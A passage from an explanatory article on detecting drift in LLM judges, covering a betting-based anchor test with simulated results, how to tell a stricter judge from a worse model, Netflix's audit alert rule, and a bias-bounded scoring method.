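2. Start with a stake of 1.
3. After every fifth live case, have the judge score one randomly chosen anchor again.
4. Multiply the stake by 1 + λ × (new gap − usual gap)/2. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier scores.
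5. Raise an alarm when the stake reaches a fixed threshold.

A second stake, with the sign of the bet reversed, detects a stricter judge. If the judge hasn't changed, gains and losses balance on average, so the expected stake stays at 1. Because the stake also can't become negative, Ville's inequality limits its chance of ever reaching 10 to at most 10%, however often the overseer looks. Li ran ten stakes at once, one for each direction on each of five criteria, and therefore set the threshold at 100.

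Suppose λ is 1 and an update raises every anchor score by 0.20. If the usual gap was the same for all anchors, each new score multiplies the stake by 1.1. The stake passes 100 after 49 anchor scores, or 245 live cases.

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, with 200 anchors. The judge changed after the first 300 answers. In one scenario, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, which raised the average score by at most 0.07 on any criterion. In the other, the judge received the stricter prompt. Li compared the betting test with the repeated ordinary test and with Page–Hinkley, a classical method for detecting changes. The table gives results from 60 runs, with the median delay measured in live cases after the change.

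| Test | False alarms without a change | New model detected | Delay | Stricter prompt detected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 3% | 97% | 498 | 97% | 370 |
| Repeated ordinary test | 75% | 73% | 130 | 73% | 138 |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 555 | 65% | 530 |

In 16 of the 60 runs, the repeated test raised its alarm before anything had changed, so its apparent speed is misleading. Li reports elsewhere in the paper that the betting test detected the new model in all 60 runs, so the 97% figure may leave out two runs with early false alarms.

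Even the best test was slow. In the typical run, the new model scored 498 answers before the alarm, and corrections based on the old model would have been wrong for all of them. The delay is long because 498 live cases include only about 100 anchor scores. With only 50 anchors and one anchor score every 20 cases, the test detected the new model in just 7% of runs. If the overseer knows when an update happened, scoring all the anchors at once is faster.

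### Telling a changed judge from a changed model

When the scores for live answers fall, either the model has become worse or the judge has become stricter. Li's method monitors the live scores with a separate test. It attributes the drop to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the live alarm or within a set waiting period after it, and to the model otherwise.

A stricter judge also lowers the live scores, so the anchor alarm has to come soon enough to keep the method from attributing the drop to the model. Li tested a large artificial shift in the judge's scores with only 50 anchors, one anchor score every 20 cases, and a waiting period of 50 cases. The method wrongly attributed the shift to the model in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one anchor score every five cases, it never made this error.

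The stricter prompt was harder to identify because its effect was smaller. With the larger anchor set and a waiting period of 50 cases, the method attributed the change to the model alone in 29 of 120 runs in which the judge had changed. A waiting period of 300 cases reduced this to 10 runs. On summaries, where the stricter prompt had a larger effect, the method made no such mistakes with the longer waiting period.

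Waiting longer delays a verdict against the model but doesn't make false alarms about the judge more likely. When the judge and the model change at once, the method flags only the judge, so the overseer has to recalibrate the judge before drawing any conclusion about the model.

### Changes that anchors miss

Anchors can't reveal drift that comes from new cases or stronger models, because the anchor cases stay the same. A judge whose specificity has fallen sharply on a new model's answers can still score old answers exactly as before. Anchors can also miss a change that affects only one topic, such as programming, if few of them cover it. If the marking standards change, the human labels become outdated and someone has to relabel the anchors.

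Changes in a pass-or-fail judge can also cancel out in the average. Suppose half of the anchors are good, and an update raises both sensitivity and specificity by 0.05. The judge still passes the same share of anchors. But if J was 0.6 before the update and 90% of the live outputs are good, the old correction now overestimates the share of good outputs by almost 7 points. Tracking the pass rates of good and bad anchors separately avoids this problem.

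### Fresh random audits

In a fresh audit, people label a random sample of recent outputs. This can detect drift from any cause, because it tests the current judge on the current model's outputs for current cases. The labels can also be used to compute a new correction. If the judge's error rates change in an audit but not on the anchors, the cause is probably a change in the outputs rather than in the judge.

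Audits take more work because they need new labels each time, especially when failures are rare. Detecting a rise in specificity from 0.7 to 0.9 with 80% probability takes about 33 labelled bad outputs, even if the overseer knows the old specificity exactly. Finding that many takes a random sample of about 66 outputs if half are bad, and about 660 if 5% are bad.

Netflix combines regular audits with an alarm rule. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that check short texts telling members why the service recommends a title. During online tests, the system produced hundreds of thousands of these texts each week, and people reviewed about 300 of them. The sample included texts that the judge had passed immediately, passed after revision or rejected, with extra weight on new titles, where drift seemed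 most likely.

At least three people rate each text, and the majority verdict counts as the truth. The system scores the judge and each person against that verdict. It raises an alert if the judge's score on any measure is more than two standard deviations below the average person's. If three people score 92%, 90% and 85%, their average is 89% and the standard deviation is 3.6 points, so the judge triggers an alert if it scores below about 82%.

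This rule allows for difficult weeks, because people also disagree more when the texts are hard to judge. But disagreement can also hide drift, because the limit drops to 65% if the three people score 95%, 85% and 75%. The comparison also slightly favors the people, since each person's vote helps decide the majority verdict.

No alert occurred during a five-week test with tens of millions of members, so Netflix's procedure for updating the judge after an alert is still untried in live use. In the weekly reviews, reviewers still found texts that met every criterion but were confusing, and comparisons of comedy specials that shared tags but came from very different cultures. Kong and colleagues note that such problems may not change the agreement scores, although each calls for a change to the marking rules.

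### Limiting the effect of unknown biases

Anchors and audits both need human labels. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a method that works without them and is meant to cover some biases that nobody has identified:

1. Score a batch of answers.
2. Change the answers in ways that shouldn't affect their quality, such as reformatting them, and score them again. The typical size of the change across the batch measures the judge's instability.
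3. Shrink all the original scores towards a central value.
4. Add a small amount of random noise. The output is the new set of scores.

The overseer chooses a tolerance τ and a small probability δ. The method guarantees that a random change of the tested kind has a probability of at most δ of moving the batch's scores by more than τ. For this to hold, the scores must be shrunk until their instability is below τ√(δ/2), which is about 0.035 when τ is 0.5 and δ is 0.01. If the judge's instability was 0.35, its scores have to shrink to about a tenth of their original spread, so a 1-point gap between two answers becomes about 0.1.

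The guarantee covers stability, not accuracy. Shrinking reduces real differences by the same factor as the bias, so it doesn't improve the ranking. A judge that gave every answer the same score would satisfy the guarantee. The proof allows any amount of noise up to a maximum, including almost none, so the guarantee comes mostly from the shrinking. A constant leniency like judge A's raises the scores of the original and reformatted answers equally, so the method can't detect it.

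Feuer and colleagues tested four older judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. The new scores correlated 61–99% with the original rankings, and most combinations of judge and bias were above 80%. The guarantee covers an unknown bias only if its effect is no larger than that of the changes the overseer tested. It also applies only to a single fixed batch, so the overseer has to measure the instability again whenever the judge or the cases change.
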